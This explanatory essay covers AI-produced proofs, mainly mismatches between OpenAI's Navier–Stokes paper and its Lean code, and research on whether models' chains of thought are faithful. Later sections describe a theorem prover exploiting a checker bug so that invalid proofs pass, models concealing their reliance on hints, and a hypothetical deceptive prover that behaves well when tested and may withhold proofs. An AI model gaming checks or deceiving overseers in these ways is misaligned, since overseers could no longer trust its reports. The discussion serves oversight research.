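The same thing happened in a proof that many people were relying on. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it had solved the problem, and released a written proof and a Lean formalisation. The result concerns a fluid driven by an external force. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes the solution as a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite.

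The Dreamers reports that, according to OpenAI, an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra found the solution, and Astra then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it. OpenAI's public repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes its contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. It lists two main theorems, one for a fluid filling all of space and one for a fluid in a periodic box. Each shows that there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no well-behaved solution lasts for all time.

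In a paper posted online on 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates from the middle of the 166-page written proof with the closest theorems in the Lean code.

One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions on a torus. A torus is like a square where anything that leaves through one edge comes back through the opposite edge. Given a function F, the problem is to find a function whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F, and to bound the size of this solution's derivatives. In the paper, bounding the solution's derivatives up to order m requires a bound on F's derivatives up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem requires a bound up to order m + 5.

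The Lean proof needs one more derivative because of a small difference in the arguments. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k, and use the fact that the more derivatives of F one can bound, the faster its high-frequency waves must shrink. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, which uses up one of the written proof's four extra derivatives. The other three make the waves shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof instead adds up terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, so it needs a fifth extra derivative.

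For a rapidly varying F, the Lean estimate gives a much looser limit than the paper's. If F is a single wave that repeats 1,000 times across the torus, its five-derivative size is more than 6,000 times its four-derivative size. The Lean estimate is a true theorem. The paper's estimate also looks true, since its argument is short and uses standard facts, but the Lean theorem does not establish it.

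The other estimate, numbered (10.19), is part of a proof that a certain flow problem cannot have two different solutions. The proof subtracts one solution from the other and shows that the difference is zero. To do this, it measures the difference inside a large ball of radius R and bounds the effects at the ball's edge. One of these effects is the pressure flux, roughly the energy that the pressure difference carries through the edge.

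Let B measure the size of the velocity difference inside the ball, and let A measure how sharply that difference varies from place to place. Up to a constant factor, the two limits on the pressure flux are:

- **Paper:** (1/R) × [(B + 1) × B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) × B^(3/4)]
- **Lean:** (B^(1/2) + 1) × (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) × B^(3/4)

The last terms agree once the 1/R is multiplied out, but the rest differ because only the Lean bound involves A. Another inequality in the paper bounds B in terms of A, but not A in terms of B, so one cannot use it to derive the paper's estimate from the Lean one.

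The arguments also differ. Both recover the pressure from the velocities with an operation called the Riesz transform, and both need a bound on how much it can enlarge functions. The paper cites a published theorem for this. The Lean proof uses an easier bound on a different measure of size and makes up the difference with a step that brings in A. A likely reason is that the paper can cite the theorem in one line, while a Lean proof needs the theorem itself, which somebody has to prove if Mathlib lacks it. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in time and the paper's version holds at "almost every" moment.

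The two limits probably serve the same purpose in the larger proof. By a standard inequality, B is at most a constant times A, plus a term that shrinks as R grows. Substituting this into either limit gives a leading term of A^(3/2)/R for large A.

### What the comparison showed and how OpenAI responded

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, but they argue that it does not guarantee that OpenAI's written proof is correct, so the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper. They make no claim about whether the written proof is in fact correct. They also predict "substantial mistranslations" in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, but they base this on a preliminary look and do not give examples.

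Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, mistakenly places the error in the Lean version and asks whether OpenAI will revise it. The kernel checked the five-derivative theorem, so that theorem is not an error. Reed also quotes Hansen as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong," though his team did not say that it was correct either. His co-author Fabian Circelli was blunter and said that formalisation "is trying to replace peer review".

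Three weeks later, mathematicians discussed the AI companies' conduct at a Royal Society meeting in London. In its report on the meeting, Hindustan Times wrote that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. That answer casts no doubt on the theorem, but it concedes the main point, since a Lean proof cannot show that a different written proof is correct. "Two distinct proofs" may overstate the difference, because the two versions could prove an estimate by different arguments and still share an overall strategy. Nobody has yet mapped how far they diverge across the whole paper.

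### Why the argument changes in translation

The translation usually uses the same loop as any AI prover's search, in which the model revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, except that the model has the written proof as a guide. Nothing in this loop compares the Lean proof with the written one. In the polynomial example, a first attempt that copied the false factorisation would fail to compile. The model would then change the factorisation, the new version would compile, and the loop would stop. It would also stop if the model replaced the whole argument instead of repairing it. When the written proof contains a false step that the rest depends on, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

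A compiled file is weaker evidence for the written proof when the translator is a strong prover. A program that could only transcribe the written steps into Lean would fail at any false step, so its success would be good evidence that the steps were right. GPT-6 Astra can often find its own way around a false step, so it might have succeeded even if the written proof contained one.

Models could separately check whether a written proof matches the proof that was checked. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which passages of the Navier–Stokes paper they suspected, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. This does not show that the model could find mismatches without being told where to look. The researchers also checked both cases by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming.

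An earlier project shows the risk of leaving such checks to AI. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for fidelity. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who read parts of the result. One of them looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Most of these errors were failures of statement fidelity, which are worse than a change of argument.

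### Translating back into prose

Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating the finished Lean proof back into prose and publishing that would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to establish that the new prose matches the Lean proof. To vindicate the original paper, someone would also have to establish that its argument is the same as the one in the new prose.

The reply is right about vindicating the original, but a back-translation can still be a useful replacement. For the polynomial, it would give a correct proof with the factorisation (x − 1)²(x + 1), and a reader who compared it with the original would see the mistake. In a proof of several million lines, though, the translator must leave out nearly everything, and the kernel again could not catch a mistake in choosing or describing the main steps.

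### A result about the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is hard in principle. They show that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

Their example is a passage from an imagined textbook. The book takes an equation with whole-number coefficients and defines n* as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but the passage assumes that n* exists.

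The equation x + y − n = 0 has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so n*, the smallest n without a solution, does not exist. Lean code for the passage still compiles, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore sets n* to 0 and r to 1, and proves the identity for r = 1. The equation x + y + 1 − n = 0 has no solution for n = 0, so in that case n* really is 0 and r is 1. Both versions of the code give the same number, but in the first it is only a default value, and the passage being translated refers to a number that does not exist.

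A faithful translator must therefore determine whether n* exists. To see why this is harder than the halting problem, suppose a machine could decide whether any program halts. For each n, it could tell whether the equation has a solution, because a search for one either stops or runs forever. It could then check n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, stopping at the first n without a solution. But if every n has a solution, the machine never stops, so it never establishes that n* doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method does better on all equations with nine or more unknowns besides n. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder without limit, which is why they claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

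The theorem concerns a machine that must give the right answer for every possible definition of this kind, so it does not make any single paper untranslatable. For one definition the answer is yes or no, and it may be easy to find, as it was for both equations above. The theorem also assumes that the machine always either translates faithfully or correctly refuses. It does not apply to a system that may answer "I cannot tell", and Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy system would have to give that answer in many cases. A careful translator could also write the assumption that n* exists into the formal statement: "if n* exists, then the identity holds". This says a little less than the textbook does, but it lets readers see the assumption.

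The halting result also doesn't explain the two Navier–Stokes mismatches. Writing m + 4 in Lean poses no undecidable question, and the model could have tried to prove the four-derivative estimate. Nothing in the translation loop prompted it to, because the five-derivative estimate was enough to reach the final theorem. The practical lesson of the halting result is only that a file that compiles may still hide an assumption that the written proof never justified.

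### What a reader can cite

In the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean code gives different support to different parts of the paper:

| Result in the paper | What the Lean code proves | Does the certificate cover the paper's version? |
|---|---|---|
| Some forced flows have no well-behaved solution for all time | The same result | Yes |
| Lemma 8.6, estimate with four extra derivatives | An estimate with five | No |
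| Estimate (10.19) on the pressure flux | A different estimate with a different proof | No |

A mathematician who needs the four-derivative estimate can check the paper's short argument for it, and one who can manage with five can cite the Lean theorem. But it would be wrong to cite Lemma 8.6 as machine-checked. Finding a similar theorem in the repository isn't enough without reading its exact formal statement. Bastounis and colleagues found that the repository contains another version of the pressure estimate, which also differs from the paper's and doesn't seem to be used in the final theorem.

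The Lean code that comes with a paper can also leave out the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), in a post on a mathematics forum, quotes Kevin Buzzard's count for OpenAI's October catalogue. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. He also points out that OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers and never claimed that it proved the main theorems.

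The wording of news reports makes it easy to miss differences between the written proof and the one that was checked. Scientific American reported OpenAI's claim that "the proof has been certified" with Lean, and added that this all but guarantees its correctness. That is accurate for the Lean proof and for the theorem, but most readers will take "the proof" to mean the 166-page paper. Quanta Magazine wrote that the *result* had been formally checked, which is safer.

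### Does the mismatch matter?

The two mismatches don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, because the theorem's certificate holds despite them. Even if an estimate in the paper turned out to be wrong, the Lean code would contain a proven substitute that leads to the same conclusion. Mathematicians often find small errors in accepted proofs, and with most published papers they have to work out the repairs themselves.

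People who formalise proofs by hand also change them. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check one of his theorems because he still had doubts about the proof. Slides by Lean (2026) record that Johan Commelin's team verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it along the way. The final Lean proof differs from Scholze's first draft, but nobody regards the experiment as a failure for that reason.

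In that case, though, the formalisers were talking to the proof's author, Scholze, and he learned what they had changed. Readers of the Navier–Stokes paper were not told which steps differed and had to find out themselves. A translator departs from the text when it cannot formalise a step as written, sometimes because Mathlib lacks a tool and sometimes because the step is false. Differences between a paper and its Lean proof are therefore a good place to look for mistakes in the paper. No one has reported a false step in the Navier–Stokes paper so far, and the two known differences look like matters of convenience.

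The written version is also the one that people learn from and reuse. Mathematicians take lemmas and methods from a paper far more often than they cite its final result, and as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (2026) notes, an error in one proof can undermine later work that builds on it. Such errors are hard to catch here. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, as saying that the paper "is not written for humans". If readers skip the careful reading because of the certificate, a wrong lemma could survive longer than it would have in an unchecked paper. Bastounis and colleagues add that future AI models will train on such texts.

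The mismatch is therefore harmless for the final theorem. But readers should give the certificate little weight for the rest of the paper, and treat each lemma like one in an unrefereed preprint until somebody has compared it with the Lean code.

### Making the match finer

AI companies could narrow the gap by writing a separate formal statement for each numbered lemma in the paper before the search for Lean proofs begins, as they do for the main theorem. The loop would then have to prove Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives, or report that it could not. Each certificate would show that its lemma is true, even if the Lean proof differed from the written one. People would still have to check that each formal statement matches the written lemma, which is a lot of work for a long paper.

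The same idea applies at any scale. If the formal version of the polynomial proof had to include p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² as a separate statement, no proof of it could compile, which would expose the mistake. For the trace theorem, the corresponding statement would be that a change of coordinates preserves the trace. Lean could prove this, which would support the written argument.

Since October, more people, including the committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, have treated whether a written proof matches the checked one as a separate question. The question takes a different form for the Riemann Hypothesis proof, because Alpöge published no full written proof to compare with the Lean code. Mathematicians who now write one from the code will have to show that it matches.

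## Whether a prover's stated reasoning matches its computation, and when that matters

Comparing a Lean file with a paper is slow, but people can read both. Testing whether a chain of thought is faithful is harder, because it requires comparing the chain of thought with the computation inside the model, and researchers can interpret only parts of that computation. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the question or the chain of thought and seeing what happens to the answer.

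### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question about chemistry. Researchers ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. The model writes several paragraphs of chemistry that never mention the professor, and answers B. The hint almost certainly changed the answer, so the chain of thought left out part of why the model chose B.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran more in 2025 with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models.

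Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. Young excluded one hint from the scoring because it only reordered the answer options, leaving no text to acknowledge. With the other five, the models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the time. Another language model judged whether the chain of thought in those runs acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7 per cent did, but the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

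How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They did so 79.4 per cent of the time when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, and 35.5 per cent of the time when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag rule-breaking.

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. Young's other method, which accepted any chain of thought that matched certain phrases and sent the rest to a panel of judges, gave 82.6 per cent overall. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent under the first method. Much of that gap probably comes from chains of thought that mention the professor but present the answer as the model's own conclusion. These contain the right phrase without admitting that the model relied on the hint. The wording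 of the hints also matters. Young's hints were more explicit than those in the earlier test, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its earlier result.

Young also warns that the results may not carry over to mathematical reasoning. Young describes an earlier experiment, closer to a prover's situation, in which Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model reported harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. The influences on a prover are mostly helpful, such as a proof memorized from its training data. If provers behave similarly, many of their chains of thought will present a memorized proof as newly derived.

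### Changing the chain of thought

Another approach is to edit the chain of thought and let the model continue from the altered text. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short, inserted mistakes into or paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after half the reasoning is gone, the model did not need that half. The effect of these edits varied a great deal from task to task.

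For the even-number theorem, a researcher could change the plan "use a + b as the witness" to "use a * b" and see which witness appears in the Lean proof. If a + b still appears, the plan may not have influenced the proof. But the model may instead have read the plan and corrected the mistake, so a single such result is inconclusive.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, leave the chain of thought unchanged and measure what the model is likely to do next. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Their program explores the most probable continuations first, tests each finished answer against a fixed rule, and adds up the probabilities of the answers that break it. It doesn't count unexplored continuations as violations, so the total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of a violation. Wadhwa and colleagues call an answer "risky" if this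 minimum is above 10 per cent.

Researchers asked two reasoning models to continue C or C++ code that stopped just before an insecure line, under instructions that pressed them to write unsafe code. They sampled 50 chains of thought for each of ten prompts from the two models. A chain counted as safe if the last code it drafted passed a security checker. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 11 of 49 safe chains (22 per cent) led to a risky answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 80 of 164 did (49 per cent). This mismatch was much rarer when the task was to avoid toxic text. Of the chains that decided to refuse, 5.8 and 3.0 per cent led to a risky answer for the two models, respectively.

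In the coding cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the code drafted in the chain of thought ended before the dangerous line, and the answer went on to include it. The draft passed the security check because it was incomplete. These chains of thought failed to reveal the risk, but they don't show that the model planned safe code and then wrote something else. With only ten prompts, the percentages could also be quite different on another sample.

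### Faithfulness and monitorability

Monitorability is how well an overseer can use a chain of thought to detect or predict the behaviour they care about. It overlaps with faithfulness, but neither guarantees the other. A chain of thought that stops one line early may be accurate as far as it goes but not help someone looking for insecure code. Austin Meek and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, found that models can appear faithful while omitting key factors, which makes them hard to monitor.

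Conversely, a monitor can learn what it needs to know from unfaithful text. A model might give a false account of how it found a lemma and, in the same text, write that it will now look for a way to make the checker skip a step. Bowen Baker and colleagues have argued that chains of thought can be highly informative in this way despite being unfaithful. AI companies now discuss monitorability publicly, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

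### The evidence on provers

Most of this research concerns general-purpose models answering questions. For theorem provers, one can ask whether the informal plan predicts the formal proof, and whether removing the chain of thought changes how many theorems the prover can prove.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, give the most direct evidence on whether a prover's proof follows its plan. Their model writes a chain of thought that breaks the theorem into lemmas, then writes a Lean proof. During training they noticed that the structure of the proof "frequently diverges" from the planned lemmas. They added a consistency reward early in training that penalised proofs for omitting any planned lemma, and they report that this improved proof accuracy, especially for complex theorems.

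Rewarding a match between the plan and the proof makes the plan a better guide to the proof, which helps anyone monitoring the prover. But the reward only compares two outputs, and a model can learn to make them agree without either describing its computation. After this training, a match is also weaker evidence that the plan guided the proof, since the model would produce one either way.

The training data may also loosen the link between the reasoning and the search. To make their first examples, Ren and colleagues had a general model, DeepSeek-V3, write a plan and a smaller prover fill in the details. They then joined the finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, so each example combined the work of two systems. They report that the team behind another prover, Kimina, started from finished formal proofs and had general models write reasoning that might have led to them. A prover trained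 on such examples learns from plausible reasoning written after the proof, not from a record of how the proof was found. Its own chain of thought still comes before its proof, so it could guide the proof.

Ren and colleagues also compared running their prover with and without a chain of thought. The table gives results for the large version, which has 671 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | With chain of thought | Without |
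|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F-test (244 problems) | 1 | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| miniF2F-test | 32 | 82.4% | 73.8% |
| miniF2F-test | 8,192 | 88.9% | 78.3% |
| PutnamBench (658 problems) | 1,024 | 49 solved | 16 solved |

On a single attempt, the difference is about as large as the statistical uncertainty. It grows with more attempts, perhaps because a prover that writes out a plan each time tries a wider range of approaches. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, 2026) gives the PutnamBench figure as 47, which hardly changes the comparison.

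By contrast, the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the prover did better on PutnamBench without a chain of thought, solving 23 problems without one and 11 with one. However, the paper notes that this version often relied on a trick with `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number. Members of the Lean community soon pointed out that the trick triggered the `apply?` bug that let unfinished proofs pass, so some of the 23 may not be proofs.

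Informal reasoning also helped in earlier and later work. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) reports that the chain-of-thought mode performed better in most settings. In *ProofCompass* (2025), a general model guides a specialised prover, and a good informal proof improved results beyond what lemma selection achieved alone. *MechMath* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on four Putnam competition problems, the system could not prove one of them without an informal proof.

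None of this measures faithfulness. The two modes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were trained differently, and the one with a chain of thought wrote about nine times as much text per problem. Its higher score shows that the extra text is useful, but useful text can still give a false account of the computation. One could test faithfulness by cutting a prover's chain of thought short or inserting a false lemma, then checking whether the formal proof changes. Lanham and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Claude, but no published study seems to have done so on a theorem prover.

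### What the certificate makes redundant

This gap in the research doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a certified theorem is true. Once there is a valid derivation, facts about the prover, including its chain of thought, add no evidence for the theorem.

The stated reasoning is redundant only as far as the check can be trusted. If the kernel might have a bug, a chain of thought that describes a plan to exploit it is a good reason to distrust the proof. Even then, checking the proof with another kernel is a better test, because it works whether or not the model wrote down what it was doing.

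Once the kernel has accepted a proof, the chain of thought is redundant only for establishing the formal statement. It still has at least four other uses.

**Predicting behaviour where there is no certificate.** A model that proves theorems may also review papers or write software that nobody has specified formally. A thousand certificates show that it can prove theorems, but not whether it reports its reasoning honestly. Anyone who plans to rely on its chain of thought in other work has to test it in that work. Young's results suggest testing several kinds of influence on the model's answers, since the same model can report one kind and leave out another.

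**Diagnosing failures.** When a search fails, Lean's error message gives the line where the script stopped, and the chain of thought may explain why the model chose that route. *LEAP* (2026) describes a system that pairs each formal attempt with an informal rationale, so that users can inspect why it proposed a step. A faithful explanation is helpful here but not essential, because if a misleading one leads a user to a bad repair, the kernel still checks that repair and the worst result is wasted time.

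**Judging claims that nobody checked.** While working on a theorem, a model may write that it tested a conjecture up to 10,000, that a lemma is already known, or that the formal statement matches the original problem. The kernel checks none of this. People can investigate the mathematical claims themselves, but to check a claim about what the model did, they need either a faithful account or a log of its actions. The final answer is a poor source for such an account. In a study that used hints, Young found keywords referring to them in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young calls this suppression, though many answers may just have been brief because the questions only asked the model to choose an option.

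**Telling a mistake from an exploit.** When a bug in a checker lets an invalid proof through, the developers can fix the bug without knowing why the model used it. But they also need to decide whether the model made an error that happened to pass or had learned to cheat, and the proof alone may not show which.

### The missing traces

The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 bug raised this question in May 2025. One of the prover's invalid proofs was meant to establish a consequence of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, by which the average of n nonnegative numbers is at least the nth root of their product. The `apply?` line was supposed to prove the inequality itself.

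The machine-learning researcher Jason Rute pointed out in the forum thread *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) that the participants had not seen the model's reasoning traces. He thought the traces might have shown the model treating the step as legitimate. Some of the suspect proofs may have had no trace, because Ren and colleagues reported the `Cardinal.toNat` trick in the mode that writes no chain of thought.

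Thomas Zhu, another participant, noticed that the proof wrote the nth root using division of natural numbers, in which 1/2 is 0. For two numbers, the formula therefore means that their average is at least 1, which is false if both are 0, so `apply?` could never have finished that step. The formula looks like an ordinary mistake, but it doesn't show whether the model then used `apply?` to try to find a proof or because training had rewarded it for doing so.

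The Lean community had faced a similar question days earlier. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved a miniF2F problem with a faulty formal statement by using `exfalso`, a tactic for showing that the hypotheses contradict each other. Zhu suggested that the model "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during training. The kernel was right to accept the proof, and the error was in the statement. But the proof looks the same whether the model knew that the statement was wrong or tried tactics until one worked.

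Reading the traces would have helped, but an admission would have been much stronger evidence than the lack of one. If a model writes that `apply?` passes the check without finishing the proof, that is strong evidence of an exploit. If it writes nothing like that, how much the probability of an exploit falls depends on how often exploiting models admit it. Suppose an exploit and an honest mistake seem equally likely at first, and honest models never write a false admission. If exploiting models admit it 70 per cent of the time, close to Young's average, a trace with no admission lowers the probability of an exploit from 50 to about 23 per cent. If they admit it 2 per cent of the time, the probability stays just under 50 per cent.

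Chen and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned those hints in their chains of thought less than 2 per cent of the time. This lower rate may be more realistic for provers, which are also trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for any proof the checker accepts.

GasStationManager proposed two ways to catch exploits without relying on the prover's own account. One was to mix known false statements into the training problems, so that an accepted "proof" of one would reveal a faulty checker. Rute doubted that a language model would try to prove a blatantly false statement. GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model that falls into the trap, they may end up with models that avoid the trap but still use the exploit.

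The other proposal was to have a different language model read the proof without access to Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both identified the `apply?` line as a problem. But both also rejected a DeepSeek proof that had passed the checkers, because they could not follow its chained tactics. Models have improved since then, but a second model that reads only the proof still cannot determine what the first model was trying to do.

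### Process or outcome?

Because the kernel checks every inference, kernel checking can look like process-based supervision. Kim and Yun (2026) come close to treating it that way in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, where they use Lean as a "symbolic process oracle". Most provers learn only from whether the whole proof passed, but theirs is also graded on each tactic.

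If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic gets full marks. If it rejects the proof, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the tactic with the error gets another. Every later tactic gets the same score as the failed one because it builds on that step. The scores come from the elaborator, the component that runs tactics, but the kernel still decides whether to accept the whole proof. The method uses no reasoning in ordinary language. Kim and Yun report that training on these scores beat training on whole-proof verdicts in most settings. The gains were modest, with one prover rising from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent on miniF2F and staying level on another benchmark, ProofNet.

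These marks measure whether each step is legal, not whether it was a good idea or why the model chose it. Suppose the model chooses a * b as its witness in the even-number theorem. Lean accepts the `refine` line that introduces it, because a * b is a natural number, and reports an error only at the `rw` line that follows. The method would therefore mark `refine` as sound and `rw` as the error, even though the mistake was choosing that witness and no later tactic could have completed the proof.

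Tactic-level marks are more detailed than the kernel's verdict on the whole proof, but both are outcome-based supervision because they grade the proof the model submitted, not the thinking that produced it.

A teacher who marks only final answers will sometimes reward a pupil who used a wrong method. A sound kernel cannot accept a theorem on the basis of an invalid proof, because it checks every step of the proof the prover submits. This removes one of the main arguments for supervising how a prover works, that a correct result can rest on bad reasoning. Other arguments remain, such as the concern that a system may get a correct result by means its overseers would not allow.

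### Is the formal proof the model's reasoning?

Someone might object that when a prover writes Lean without a chain of thought, the proof and the reasoning are the same thing, because the proof is the only reasoning it writes down and each line influences the next. Ren and colleagues noticed that in this mode their large model often added short plain-language comments to its proofs, which resemble a brief chain of thought.

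Earlier work has treated a formal text as a faithful explanation. Young describes a 2023 method by Qing Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program faithfully explains the answer because the answer comes only from running it. A Lean proof likewise explains why the kernel accepts a theorem, since acceptance depends only on the proof object.

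Neither text explains why the model wrote it. A prover that remembers the even-number proof and a prover that finds it by trial and error may submit the same script, which can't accurately describe both computations.

The objection is right about the question mathematicians usually ask, which is what reasoning supports a theorem. The formal proof answers that question, though it may be hard to read. To learn how the model found the proof, or whether it would have taken a shortcut if the checker had allowed one, we need evidence about the model itself.

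## What a certificate does not show about goals, omissions and conduct

Three hypothetical AI provers submit identical Lean files proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. The honest one worked out the proof. The careless one sent the kernel hundreds of half-random scripts until one passed. The deceptive one found the proof at once and submitted it because a good record will get it more important work, in which it intends to harm its users.

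The kernel accepts all three copies, and a better test of the file would not tell them apart. A human expert, or another AI model trained to spot deception, would see the same text each time and have no reason to judge the copies differently. Any of the three AIs could have written the file, so nobody can tell from the certificate which one did.

A long record of certificates doesn't show that a prover is honest. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a prover is deceptive. If deceptive provers submit valid proofs as often as honest ones do, the chance is still 1 per cent after a thousand accepted proofs.

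The provers do differ outside the file. We could identify the careless one from a log of rejected candidates, though the honest and deceptive provers might have identical logs. Real deceivers may also be clumsier than the one in the thought experiment. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's use of the `apply?` bug, for example, was visible in its proofs. The thought experiment covers the harder case, in which a system can achieve its goal without cheating on the theorem.

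An overseer with the certificate still has to ask why the system produced the proof, who chose the theorem, what the system left out, what it did during the search, and what else the file contains.

### Why the system produced the proof

For an overseer's purposes, an AI system's intent is what it steers towards across many situations, whether or not it has anything like human wishes. A proof is one action in one situation. If the checker is sound, the certificate shows that the proof is valid. It doesn't show whether the system aims to help its users, get reward or gain a good reputation, because proving the theorem serves all of these aims.

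Evidence about intent has to come from situations in which different aims lead to different actions. Overseers could give a prover a checker with a known bug and see whether the prover reports the bug or exploits it. They could ask the prover to describe a failed search when it has reason to think nobody kept a log, then compare its description with the log they did keep. The chain of thought may also reveal a bad aim, to the extent that it faithfully reflects the prover's reasoning.

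The deceptive prover in the thought experiment would behave well whenever it recognised that it was being tested. A more capable system is better at recognising tests, so its good results are weaker evidence that it is not deceptive. They are still stronger evidence than another thousand certificates, because a deceptive system might fail the tests.

### Who chose the theorem

A Lean file does not record who chose its formal statement or what alternatives they passed over. That choice can matter more than the proof, because a program proven to factor very large numbers quickly would break much of the encryption in use today, and its certificate would look no different from one for a harmless theorem.

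OpenAI's October 2026 catalogue shows how much selection can precede the publication of a set of certificates. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems in an evaluation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Staff then picked the results they considered most significant and grouped them into families, according to CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). Each of the 372 families can contain a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs.

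OpenAI therefore selected problems before the model ran and results afterwards. Its reasons were partly commercial, at least for the most famous problem. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, it turned its model on the Millennium Prize problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. This doesn't make the Navier–Stokes certificate any less valid, but the rivalry is better evidence than the Lean code of what the company will have its models work on next.

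Many mathematicians objected to the choice itself. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel that OpenAI helped set up, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before the catalogue appeared. Its recommendations open with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, which other researchers can't use. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* takes its title from the Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body that rejected the release two days after it came out. The association's members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so it does not speak for the whole field. But its objection would still apply if every manuscript had a flawless certificate.

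Prompts are better evidence than a certificate about who set the goal. For example, Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from Anthropic's summer work on weaknesses in cryptography, in which people told Claude they were "not looking for low hanging fruit" and wanted hard findings. Claude therefore did not choose the difficulty by itself. OpenAI published neither the prompts for its October results nor the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

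An AI prover's choices will matter more if it begins to propose theorems as well as prove them. AlphaProof already generates variants of a hard problem to learn from. To judge such a system's agenda, an overseer would need to see the conjectures it considered and dropped, and none of those would have a certificate.

### What the system left out

A certificate supports the theorem it proves, but no conclusion follows from the lack of a certificate alone. A search can fail on a provable statement, as Kang and Kim's proposition implies. An untrusted prover may also have found a proof and withheld it.

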